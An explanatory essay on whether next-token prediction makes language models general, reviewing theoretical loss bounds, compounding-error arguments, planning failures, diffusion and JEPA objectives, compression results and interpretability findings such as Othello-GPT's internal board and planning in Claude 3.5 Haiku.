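If a very good predictor has an average excess loss of ε = 0.01 and a task makes up 5% of the text, the predictor's excess loss on that task is at most 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. Since e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82, the model gives the task's tokens, on a geometric average, at least about 82% of the probability that a perfect predictor would. If the task has only one right answer at each step, the model must usually give that answer a fairly high probability. Low loss therefore does imply competence at a common task, whatever method the model uses.

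Sutskever's detective novel is a much less favourable case. The culprit's name is one token in 100,000, so f = 0.00001 and, with ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,000. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5, so a bound of 1,000 doesn't rule out even uniform guessing. At this ε, the bound is useless for any task that takes up less than about one token in 1,150. Such tasks can still account for a lot of text, since 0.00001 of ten trillion training tokens is 100 million tokens, the length of a thousand novels.

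This is the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on one task. Saunshi and colleagues make the same calculation for a task that makes up 0.1% of the text, and add that in practice the errors may be spread more evenly. Tasks also share skills, so a model that learned subtraction from millions of bills may be able to use it in a rare kind of puzzle. Whether it can depends on how the network learns and what it has learned, and we can't determine either from its average loss.

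### Theorems about what a good predictor can do

Saunshi and colleagues proved a related bound for classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. One way to do this with a language model is to add "This movie is" to the review and compare the probabilities of words like "good" and "boring". They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it with a classification loss of at most τ, with no weight larger than B. For a model with excess loss ε, the classification loss is then at most

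τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

where γ, like f, measures how large a share of the text the task's inputs make up. This holds for any kind of language model, but it is loose. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and B = 1, the second term is 0.63. A classifier that gave every review a neutral score would have a loss of 1 on one of the standard measures. Even B = 1 is optimistic, because it requires the telling words to take up all the probability after the prompt. If they take up a tenth of it, B has to be about 10 and the second term grows to 6.3.

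The assumption that such tasks are natural has better support. Saunshi and colleagues built a classifier that used only the probabilities a small GPT-2 gave to 30 or fewer words. It correctly labelled 82.6% of the sentences in a standard sentiment test. Fine-tuning GPT-2 raised this to 91.4%.

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as inferring a hidden concept from the examples in a prompt. They proved that as the number of examples grows, the model's answers become as accurate as the concept allows. This was hard to prove because prompts don't read like the documents the model was trained on. A biography that gives Einstein's nationality usually goes on to his occupation, while a prompt might jump to Gandhi's nationality. These jumps mislead the model, so each example has to provide more information about the concept than the jump obscures.

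The theorem assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and output a token at each one. It also assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in the training text. The last assumption matters most for generality. Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset had five concepts, and in-context learning failed when prompts used new ones. It also failed when all the training documents shared one concept. The theorem supports the view that a model can recognise tasks from its training, but leaves open whether it can learn others.

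At the same loss, larger transformers did modestly better. A 16-layer model got 85% of in-context questions right, and a 12-layer model got 81%. But an LSTM, an older type of network, got 96% right with a slightly worse loss, 1.35 rather than 1.33. Xie and colleagues suggest the LSTM did well because its structure resembles the process that generated the data.

Later work on the Bayesian account is mixed. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes versions with weaker assumptions and a study in which transformers behaved like Bayesian predictors even on kinds of functions absent from their training. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence against the account. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner shouldn't expect its predictions to drift in any particular direction as it sees more examples, but researchers found that language models violate this condition.

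*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a broader result. For any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of texts from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. A linear predictor scores each possible token with a weighted sum of its inputs and picks the one with the highest score. It can't tell in one step whether exactly one of two switches is on, but it can write down whether at least one is on, then whether both are, and then subtract the second answer from the first. This works because each token it writes becomes an input to the next step, so each step needs only a weighted sum.

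But the training texts have to spell out these steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a problem requires its length complexity. He trained a simple network, with 775 million weights and none of the attention layers that transformers use, on four-digit multiplications with every step written out. It got 96.9% of new ones exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4, although GPT-4 could do many things that this network couldn't. Malach's theorem refutes the claim that next-token prediction can teach only shallow tasks, but the breadth of what a model learns still depends on the text, and people rarely write out every step of their thinking.

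Cao and Vempala address longer passages. They imagine a distinguisher, a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 whenever a derivation contains a mistake, for example. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for real ones. A simple inequality in their paper limits this advantage, and in terms of ε it becomes

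advantage ≤ √(kε / 2)

With ε = 0.01, a test of eight tokens can have an advantage of at most 0.2. For 200 tokens the limit is 1, which no test can exceed anyway.

Their main theorem gives a stronger guarantee for recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a working memory forward. If a distinguisher has an advantage of a, a somewhat larger network could lower the loss by at least a²/(4k) by making the continuations the distinguisher flags less probable. So if a somewhat larger network can't lower the loss by that much, no distinguisher of the relevant size has that advantage. Nobody has to know what the distinguisher tests for, so minimising one loss covers grammar, arithmetic and logic alike, provided that a small enough program can check them. Of these theorems, this one comes closest to proving the meta-task argument.

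The theorem requires training to find the lowest possible loss for each size of network, which real training doesn't guarantee. The network's size grows moderately with k, but the number of internal steps the theorem allows grows exponentially. This exponential growth is hard to avoid, because a small program can check some answers that are very hard to find, such as the prime factors in Yudkowsky's example. The advantage is also an average over all positions in the text, so if a task occupies 1% of positions, a test for it can't have an advantage above 0.01, however badly the model does. The theorem therefore guarantees little about rare tasks, as does the ε/f bound.

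### Compounding errors

Cao and Vempala present their theorem as an answer to the worry that a model's errors accumulate as it writes. But their distinguishers always start from real text, so the theorem doesn't cover a model that has already written several pages of its own.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. His post, which the Japanese note *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, defines e as the probability that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

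(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, a 200-token answer is correct about 13% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. He still called these models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds nothing wrong with the algebra but questions the assumption that errors are independent and unrecoverable. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman responded by asking whether training might pull a model back towards the truth.

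Independence is the less important of the two assumptions. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step if everything before it is right. The chain rule gives the chance of no mistakes as the product of the (1 − e) terms, without assuming independence. This product shrinks exponentially only if e stays about the same throughout. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text, and a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend heavily on distant context. If the risk of 0.01 applied only to that 9%, a 200-token answer would contain 18 risky tokens and be correct 83% of the time.

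The ability to recover from mistakes makes a bigger difference. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that has gone wrong corrects itself with probability r. Over a long text, the share of steps at which it is on track settles at r / (e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that share stays at about 91% however much longer the text gets. A proof or a program only has to be right in its final version, so a model that makes mistakes along the way can still succeed if it corrects them.

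This reply works only if the model, or the software around it, can recognise a mistake, which is much easier for a sum than for a claim about someone's motives. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) defends a version of LeCun's view with a theorem that the quality of decisions decays exponentially over one long run. The theorem assumes that every step adds some uncertainty and that the model's internal state can't preserve an unlimited history exactly. But the paper also finds that splitting the run into shorter segments, with a reset between them, suppresses the decay. Compounding error is a reason to check long work and break it up. It is weak evidence that a model is narrow, because it limits how long a model can work without correction, not how many kinds of work it can do.

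### A task that training on correct prefixes fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan think the argument about compounding errors leaves out a deeper problem. That argument applies to a model that has learned to predict the next token accurately but makes mistakes while generating text. Software that checks each step and backtracks could correct those mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan looked for a task on which a model never learns to predict accurately.

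In the task, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose each point is labeled with a number, and one path runs 12, 7, 40, 3 while the other runs 12, 25, 61, 88. The prompt lists the links in random order (61–88, 12–7, 25–61 and so on), followed by the start, 12, and the goal, 88. The right answer is 12, 25, 61, 88. Choosing between 7 and 25 at the start requires looking several links ahead, but working backward from 88 is easy because only one link leads into each point.

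During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. After "12, 25" it only has to find the link that starts with 25, and after "61" the link that starts with 61. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn about planning only from the first choice. Getting that choice right takes several backward look-ups in a row. A model that gets most of them right still does no better than chance, so partial progress provides no training signal.

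The researchers trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 examples. All the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than guessing, choosing the right one of d paths about 1/d of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed the path it began to its end, even if it was the wrong path.

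This failure barely raises the loss. With two paths, a model that cannot find the right one and guesses has an excess loss of about 0.69 on the first choice and close to zero on every other token of the answer.

Two changes to the training helped. When the models had to write the path backward, from the goal to the start, even small ones learned the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier answers with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training examples.

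The second change is close to multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several future tokens from the same beginning. By the chain rule, a perfect next-token predictor already determines the probabilities of longer continuations, so the new objective doesn't require extra knowledge, but it changes what training is likely to find. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested it on graphs with two paths of five points. Predicting one extra token brought accuracy to 100% with half a million examples, while next-token training stayed at 50%. They also proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer, that multi-token training leads the first layer to pick out the goal and the second to find the point before it.

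The gains on other problems varied. On 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. On Countdown, where it has to reach a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token objectives made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. Its own method, which trains models to predict their next internal state instead, did well on the path task. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several internal steps ahead before it outputs a token, and train those steps on the tokens that follow. This beat ordinary next-token training on mazes and Sudoku.

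Transformers can, however, learn the path task through next-token training. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got ordinary transformers to near-perfect accuracy on most of their graphs by training them on up to 50 million different examples and counting the loss on the description of the graph as well as on the answer. Without the loss on the graph, the models failed. Pretraining also counts the loss on every token, so the original failure is weaker evidence against pretraining than against training on answers alone. But the transformers failed on some graphs even with 50 million examples, and they needed far more examples than diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order and learned to start from the goal.

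Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps ahead models can learn to look without writing anything down. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, so that it couldn't work up from easier ones. A small transformer trained from scratch reached three steps, GPT-4o reached five after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its hidden reasoning turned off and only a few examples in the prompt. Models trained on five-step graphs could then solve some eight-step ones, although models trained directly on eight-step graphs learned nothing, so finding the method was harder than using it. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

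## Whether the breadth comes from the objective or from the data

Most of the theorems about what a good predictor can do depend on what its training text contains. Researchers can test how much the text matters by training a next-token predictor on other kinds of data, or by training on the same text with a different objective. If breadth comes from next-token prediction itself, it should remain when the data changes and disappear when the objective changes.

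### Predicting pixels, moves and DNA

In 2020, OpenAI trained Image GPT, a set of models with GPT-2's architecture, to predict the next pixel in a picture. Each picture became a sequence of pixels, each in one of 512 colours. The pictures were only 32 to 64 pixels on a side, because even the smallest made a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The largest model had 6.8 billion weights, over four times as many as GPT-2.

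Image GPT could complete a partial picture plausibly. It also learned a good deal about what pictures show, although its training included no labels. To measure this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.3% for the best rival method. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it scored 72.0%, below the best rival's 76.5%. Models that predicted pixels better also produced more accurate classifiers. The most useful activity came from the middle of the network, perhaps because the later layers use information from the earlier ones to predict a pixel's colour.

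This supports the idea that predicting something well can require learning about whatever produced it. But sorting the pictures took labelled examples and an extra classifier. GPT-2 will attempt a summary if someone types "TL;DR:" after an article, but there is no equivalent way to ask Image GPT what is in a picture. OpenAI suggested that this is because answers often follow questions in text, and summaries often follow passages, so the data contain many of the tasks that people later want done. A sequence of pixels doesn't clearly contain a label for the picture. The same objective and the same kind of network therefore produced a model that specialised in small pictures. It also needed far more computing than a rival with similar performance. One version took about 2,500 days on a single graphics chip, while the rival took about 70.

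Models trained on game records are narrower still. The Othello network that Marcus treats as an exception learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. Its vocabulary consists of squares on the board, so it can propose a move but can't explain one or play draughts. It may represent the board internally, but that would be knowledge of Othello only.

DNA has an alphabet of four letters, A, C, G and T. Models such as Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learn to predict the next letter in the genomes of many species. They can write new sequences that resemble natural ones. They can also compare the probability of a gene with and without a mutation. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a mutation that makes the gene less probable is more likely to do damage. But a model trained only on DNA can't name the disease that a mutation causes, because its training data contains no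 words.

These models couldn't show much breadth even if they had it, since a network that outputs only board squares can't write a recipe. Still, they refute the claim that next-token prediction makes a system general regardless of its training data.

### Filling in blanks

The opposite test keeps the text and changes the objective. In 2018, Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. In 2020, OpenAI reported that models of this type had outperformed GPT-style models on most language tasks. However, developers usually had to fine-tune BERT for each task, and it was poorly suited to writing because its training hid only about 15% of the tokens in a text, which did little to prepare it to write one from scratch.

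Diffusion language models fix this by hiding a different share each time. The training software picks a fraction t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. With t = 0.5, "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The ___ sat ___ the ___". The model then predicts the hidden tokens, and its loss on the text is

loss = average over t of (1/t) × [sum over hidden tokens of −ln p(token | visible tokens)]

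Dividing by t makes up for hiding fewer tokens when t is small. To generate text, the software starts with a row of blanks. The model predicts all of them at once, the software keeps the most probable predictions, and the process repeats until no blanks remain.

LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, could follow instructions and learn from examples in the prompt, so neither ability depends on next-token training. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, iLLaDA, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger diffusion model. Both papers compare their models with Qwen models, which Alibaba trained on next-token prediction. The table gives average scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Each row uses a different set of tests, so scores are comparable only within a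 row.

| Diffusion model | Next-token model | Stage | Diffusion score | Next-token score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 63.9 | 63.3 |
| iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | After post-training | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| LLaDA MoE v2 30B | Qwen3 30B | Base | 58.6 | 64.4 |

The diffusion models are clearly broad, though the larger one scores noticeably lower than the model it is compared with. It also trained on less text, 23.5 trillion tokens against 36 trillion. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the ten-point gap after post-training to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not, and they note that the comparison isn't fully matched. The original LLaDA averaged 51.1 on the tests in the first row. Its successor scored nearly 13 points higher with the same pretraining objective, more than five times as much text and some design changes.

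Some diffusion models are not good evidence here, because part of their breadth may come from next-token training. Dream, which both papers also test, began as a Qwen model trained on next-token prediction. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion was trained on the diffusion and next-token objectives together.

The choice of objective greatly affects how much computing training takes. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 small models on the same collection of text for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. A model that filled in blanks anywhere in the text needed 12.8 times as much computing as a next-token model to reach the same loss. When models worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens, filling in the blanks within each block, the best design needed 7.8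 times as much. With blocks of four tokens, it needed 3.0 times as much. Using blocks of one token would be next-token prediction, so the gap narrowed as the objective came closer to it.

Diffusion also changes the objective less than it seems to. The chain rule works in any order, so you can calculate the probability of "the cat sat" by starting from "sat" and working backwards or from "the" and working forwards. Wang and colleagues explain that the diffusion loss equals the average loss of a model that predicts the tokens one at a time in random order. The success of diffusion models therefore shows that breadth doesn't depend on predicting tokens from left to right, but it leaves open whether breadth depends on predicting the missing parts of a text.

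### Predicting an abstract description

Yann LeCun proposes a bigger change. He considers large language models a dead end and has left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Part of his argument compares the text available to a model with what a child sees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

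The calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much a learner can get from data. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in 120 megabytes and learns very little, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of work into a few megabytes. Children born blind also learn to reason. LeCun may still be right that text contains too little information about how objects move and how they feel to the touch, but that would be a reason to add other data, not necessarily to abandon next-token prediction.

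His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), usually changes both. An encoder turns each observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called an encoding. A second network, the predictor, uses the current encoding, and often a planned action, to predict the next encoding. In *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, Triggs (2026) gives the example of a robot reaching for a cup. The robot needs to know where the cup will be but not how every reflection on it will look, and an encoding can leave the reflections out. The loss has roughly this form:

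loss = (distance between predicted and actual encoding)² + λ × (penalty for encodings that bunch together)

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the encoder could give every observation the same encoding, which would be perfectly predictable but carry no information about the observations.

By late 2026, JEPAs had proved useful mainly for planning machines' movements. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, stacked several of them in *H-JEPA*, with each level predicting further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 73% of the time with three levels, compared with 18% with one. The upper levels kept track of the robot's place in the maze but not the position of its legs, much as a person planning a walk doesn't plan each step. Three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, however, probably because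 the recordings were too short to train them. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) reports that a different design succeeded 89.7% of the time on tasks involving contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs.

According to Triggs, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC controlled a real robot in a laboratory and completed between 65% and 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, after extra training on robot video. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that the model plans an action in about 16 seconds, while a system that generates the future pixel by pixel takes about four minutes. These results support LeCun's view that a planner can ignore most details. But they cover only a few physical tasks, a much narrower range than what chatbots do.

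One experiment applied the idea to text, which allows a more direct comparison with next-token prediction. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, LeCun (2026) and his co-author trained a JEPA on pairs of texts about the same scene, such as two captions for one photograph, and measured how closely its encodings of texts matched vision networks' encodings of the corresponding images. The JEPA needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction on the same texts to reach the same agreement. A version with 109 million weights agreed with the vision networks better than any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion weights.

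This is good evidence that a different objective can teach some things about the world from text much more efficiently. But the pairing gives the JEPA extra information about which texts describe the same scene. Agreement with vision networks is also only one ability, and a system could have it without being able to add numbers or write a program.

### Compressing Wikipedia

Because good prediction is equivalent to good compression, file compressors can be used as text predictors. Barry (2026) tried this with gzip in *Can gzip be a language model?* Gzip saves space by replacing repeated passages with pointers to earlier copies. Barry gave it some Shakespeare, had software try many continuations of a prompt, and kept the ones that made the compressed file smallest. The output had speakers' names in capitals and lines such as "Pray now, nocamest thou to a morsel", but it did not make sense,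 as expected from a weak predictor of text.

*tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) describes a much better compressor, a network with 163 million weights that took second place on a long-running benchmark in September 2026 by compressing a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.4 million. That total includes the decoder and a small pretrained network, which provides the starting weights. The full network then learns as it works through the file, as in the prequential coding that Greene describes.

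The compressed file is 10.5% of the original size. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) found that Chinchilla 1B, a general language model with about six times as many weights, compressed the same file to 11.3%, not counting its weights. Chinchilla was at a disadvantage because it saw only 2,048 bytes at a time and its weights were not updated on the file. Even so, a small network fitted to one encyclopedia can predict it about as well as a larger network trained on a much wider range of text. A network would learn little from that file about how to hold a conversation or fix a program. He calls compression of a single file a limited measure of intelligence.

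He also cites *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which found that the better a language model compresses unfamiliar text, the better it tends to do on benchmarks. The two results are compatible. These models generally train on a broad mixture of text, so a lower loss on new text usually means that a model has learned more from the mixture. If a predictor is trained on only one source, a low loss on that source doesn't show that it has learned anything broader.

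Delétang and colleagues also tested Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, on greyscale pictures and recordings of speech, both cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. It compressed the pictures to between 43% and 48% of their original size, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and the speech to between 16% and 21%. PNG, a format made for images, compressed the pictures to 58.5%, and FLAC, made for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3%. As expected, Chinchilla couldn't compress random data. It isn't a practical compressor, because its weights would take up 140 times as much space as the data.

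The probable explanation is in-context learning. The model picks up a pattern from the start of each piece, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness, and uses it to predict the rest. This breadth is real but modest. The model adapted to kinds of data it had almost certainly never seen, but when Chinchilla completed the right half of a picture, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's.

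They also trained small networks on Wikipedia alone. One with 3.2 million weights compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% of its size but more than doubled the size of the pictures and the speech. A compressor makes data bigger when it gives low probabilities to what comes next. Chinchilla was trained on more varied text and had far more weights, so comparing it with these networks can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of size. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the network with 3.2 million weights did much better on Wikipedia than one with 200,000 and worse on pictures and speech.

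### Six years of better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to measure how much data have contributed to progress in pretraining. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes, which cover architecture and training details, run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole web. They couldn't compare losses because the training texts differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

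Replacing the 2019 text with the better 2025 text cut the computing needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the new text helped old recipes nearly as much as new ones.

The largest models in the study used 10^19 arithmetic operations in training, about one thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb worse text. They also point out that many improvements to models mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, which a study of small runs can't detect. Some developers choose text by predicting which pages will raise test scores, so part of the gain may come from text that resembles the tests.

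Every model in the study learned by next-token prediction, so the study compares data with recipes and shows how much a model's abilities can change while the objective stays the same. It didn't test what a different objective would have done.

### What is left for the objective

The evidence suggests that breadth comes mainly from the data. Next-token prediction produced specialists when the data were pixels, game moves or DNA, and diffusion models trained on varied text became broad without next-token prediction. This weakens the argument that language models must be narrow because they have a single training objective, since the same objective produces very different systems depending on the data. It also means that next-token prediction is a general task only when the model is trained on text about many subjects.

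But varied data aren't enough. Suppose we train a network on the whole web, but only to identify the language of each page. Its training data would include everything GPT-3 was trained on, but it could succeed by recognising a few common words, so it wouldn't need to learn arithmetic or history. The objective also has to reward a model for learning what the data contain. Next-token prediction does this because every token affects the loss, and filling in blanks does it because any token may be hidden.

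Next-token prediction is therefore one of several objectives that can produce broad abilities from text, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues it needed the least compute. Nobody yet knows how different an objective could be and still work. Training a JEPA on the same text as Qwen3 and scoring it on the same fifteen tests would be a much better way to find out than training another diffusion model, because a JEPA wouldn't have to predict the text itself.

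## What interpretability research finds inside text predictors

A network trained on varied text can do many tasks, but it might use a few general methods or thousands of tricks that each work in only one context. To find out which, interpretability researchers study the network's internal activity, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing its probabilities. They read information from that activity, and they also change it and check what happens to the output.

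### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example is the Othello network that Marcus accepts as an exception to his claim that language models lack world models. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

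Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as "C5, D6, E3". Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The lists contained no board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with one opening, a quarter of the possible games. That copy's error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

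They then trained probes to tell from Othello-GPT's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained Othello-GPT misclassified about a quarter. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes did badly because Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained on this distinction was right up to 99.6% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that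 all of them learned the layout of the board.

But a probe shows only that information is present in a network, not that the network uses it. The list of moves determines the board, so traces of the board appear in any network that processes the list, even an untrained one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer network from which a probe could read the board, although the network didn't use that information to choose its moves, and a four-layer network that did use it.

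To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal board, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity partway through the computation until the probe's reading for one square changed colour, then let the computation continue. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, and it is Black's turn. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. Turning the white disc black on the internal board removes this reason for the move, although the network's input is still the same list of moves. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the edited board. Over 1,000 tests, they differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

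Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach. The average error was 0.06 moves, against 2.59 without the edit. Othello-GPT can't have memorised the answers for these boards, because no training game could have contained them. This is strong evidence against the view that training on form can teach only which forms tend to go together, at least if that means something like a keyboard's table of counts. The names of squares are pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, yet the network used them to work out a position that its training data never showed.

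Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it also has a shortcut, since few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut at once.

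### What would make a mechanism general

A mechanism that helps make a language model general should work on unfamiliar inputs, which Block's look-up table can't do, and serve more than one kind of task. The network also has to rely on the mechanism, which researchers can check by editing it or switching it off.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board works in unfamiliar positions and the network relies on it, but it serves only Othello. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks on several Othello-like games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could edit the board representation in a second game nearly as well as a probe trained on the second game, so the network had reused much of one representation. This reuse is modest because the games were so similar.

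Induction heads are much simpler and far more widely useful. An attention head is a part of a transformer that fetches information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads, in different layers, that work together to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the heads make B more probable.

Suppose a story introduces a woman called Vorkel Tamsin, and each name is one token. One head gives each token a record of the token before it, so "Tamsin" carries a record of "Vorkel". When "Vorkel" appears again, a second head, the induction head, finds the token with that record and raises the probability of "Tamsin". This can work even if the name never appeared in the training text. The same two heads can continue a variable name in a program, a phrase in a contract or a string of random tokens.

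*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much language models rely on induction heads. Researchers gave the models artificial token sequences whose patterns they could learn only from the prompt, then switched off all the induction heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then performed no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

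Next-token training can therefore produce a mechanism that works on almost any content. Induction heads can't do subtraction or write proofs by themselves, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that they play a major role in how large models learn all kinds of tasks from a prompt, beyond literal copying. The test with artificial sequences supports this claim for a narrower set of patterns.

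### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Othello researchers knew to look for a board, but nobody knows in advance what there is to find in a model trained on the whole web. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to the public in 2024. They built a second network that imitates part of Haiku using 30 million "features", each of which tends to be active for something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others, then tested the resulting explanation by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

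One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento", so Haiku had used the state as an intermediate step. They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which means Haiku uses both the shortcut and the two-step method.

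A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether a next-token predictor looks further ahead than the next token. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line-break token, before Haiku began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for a new last word in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases Haiku ended the line with that word, usually after rewording the line to lead up to it.

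Pretraining rewards a network for preparing a rhyme early if that helps it predict the end of the line, so this planning is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. According to the essay *The Cathedral and the Stones*, a 2026 study by Maar, Paperno and colleagues found similar planning in several families of models, including some with only a billion weights.

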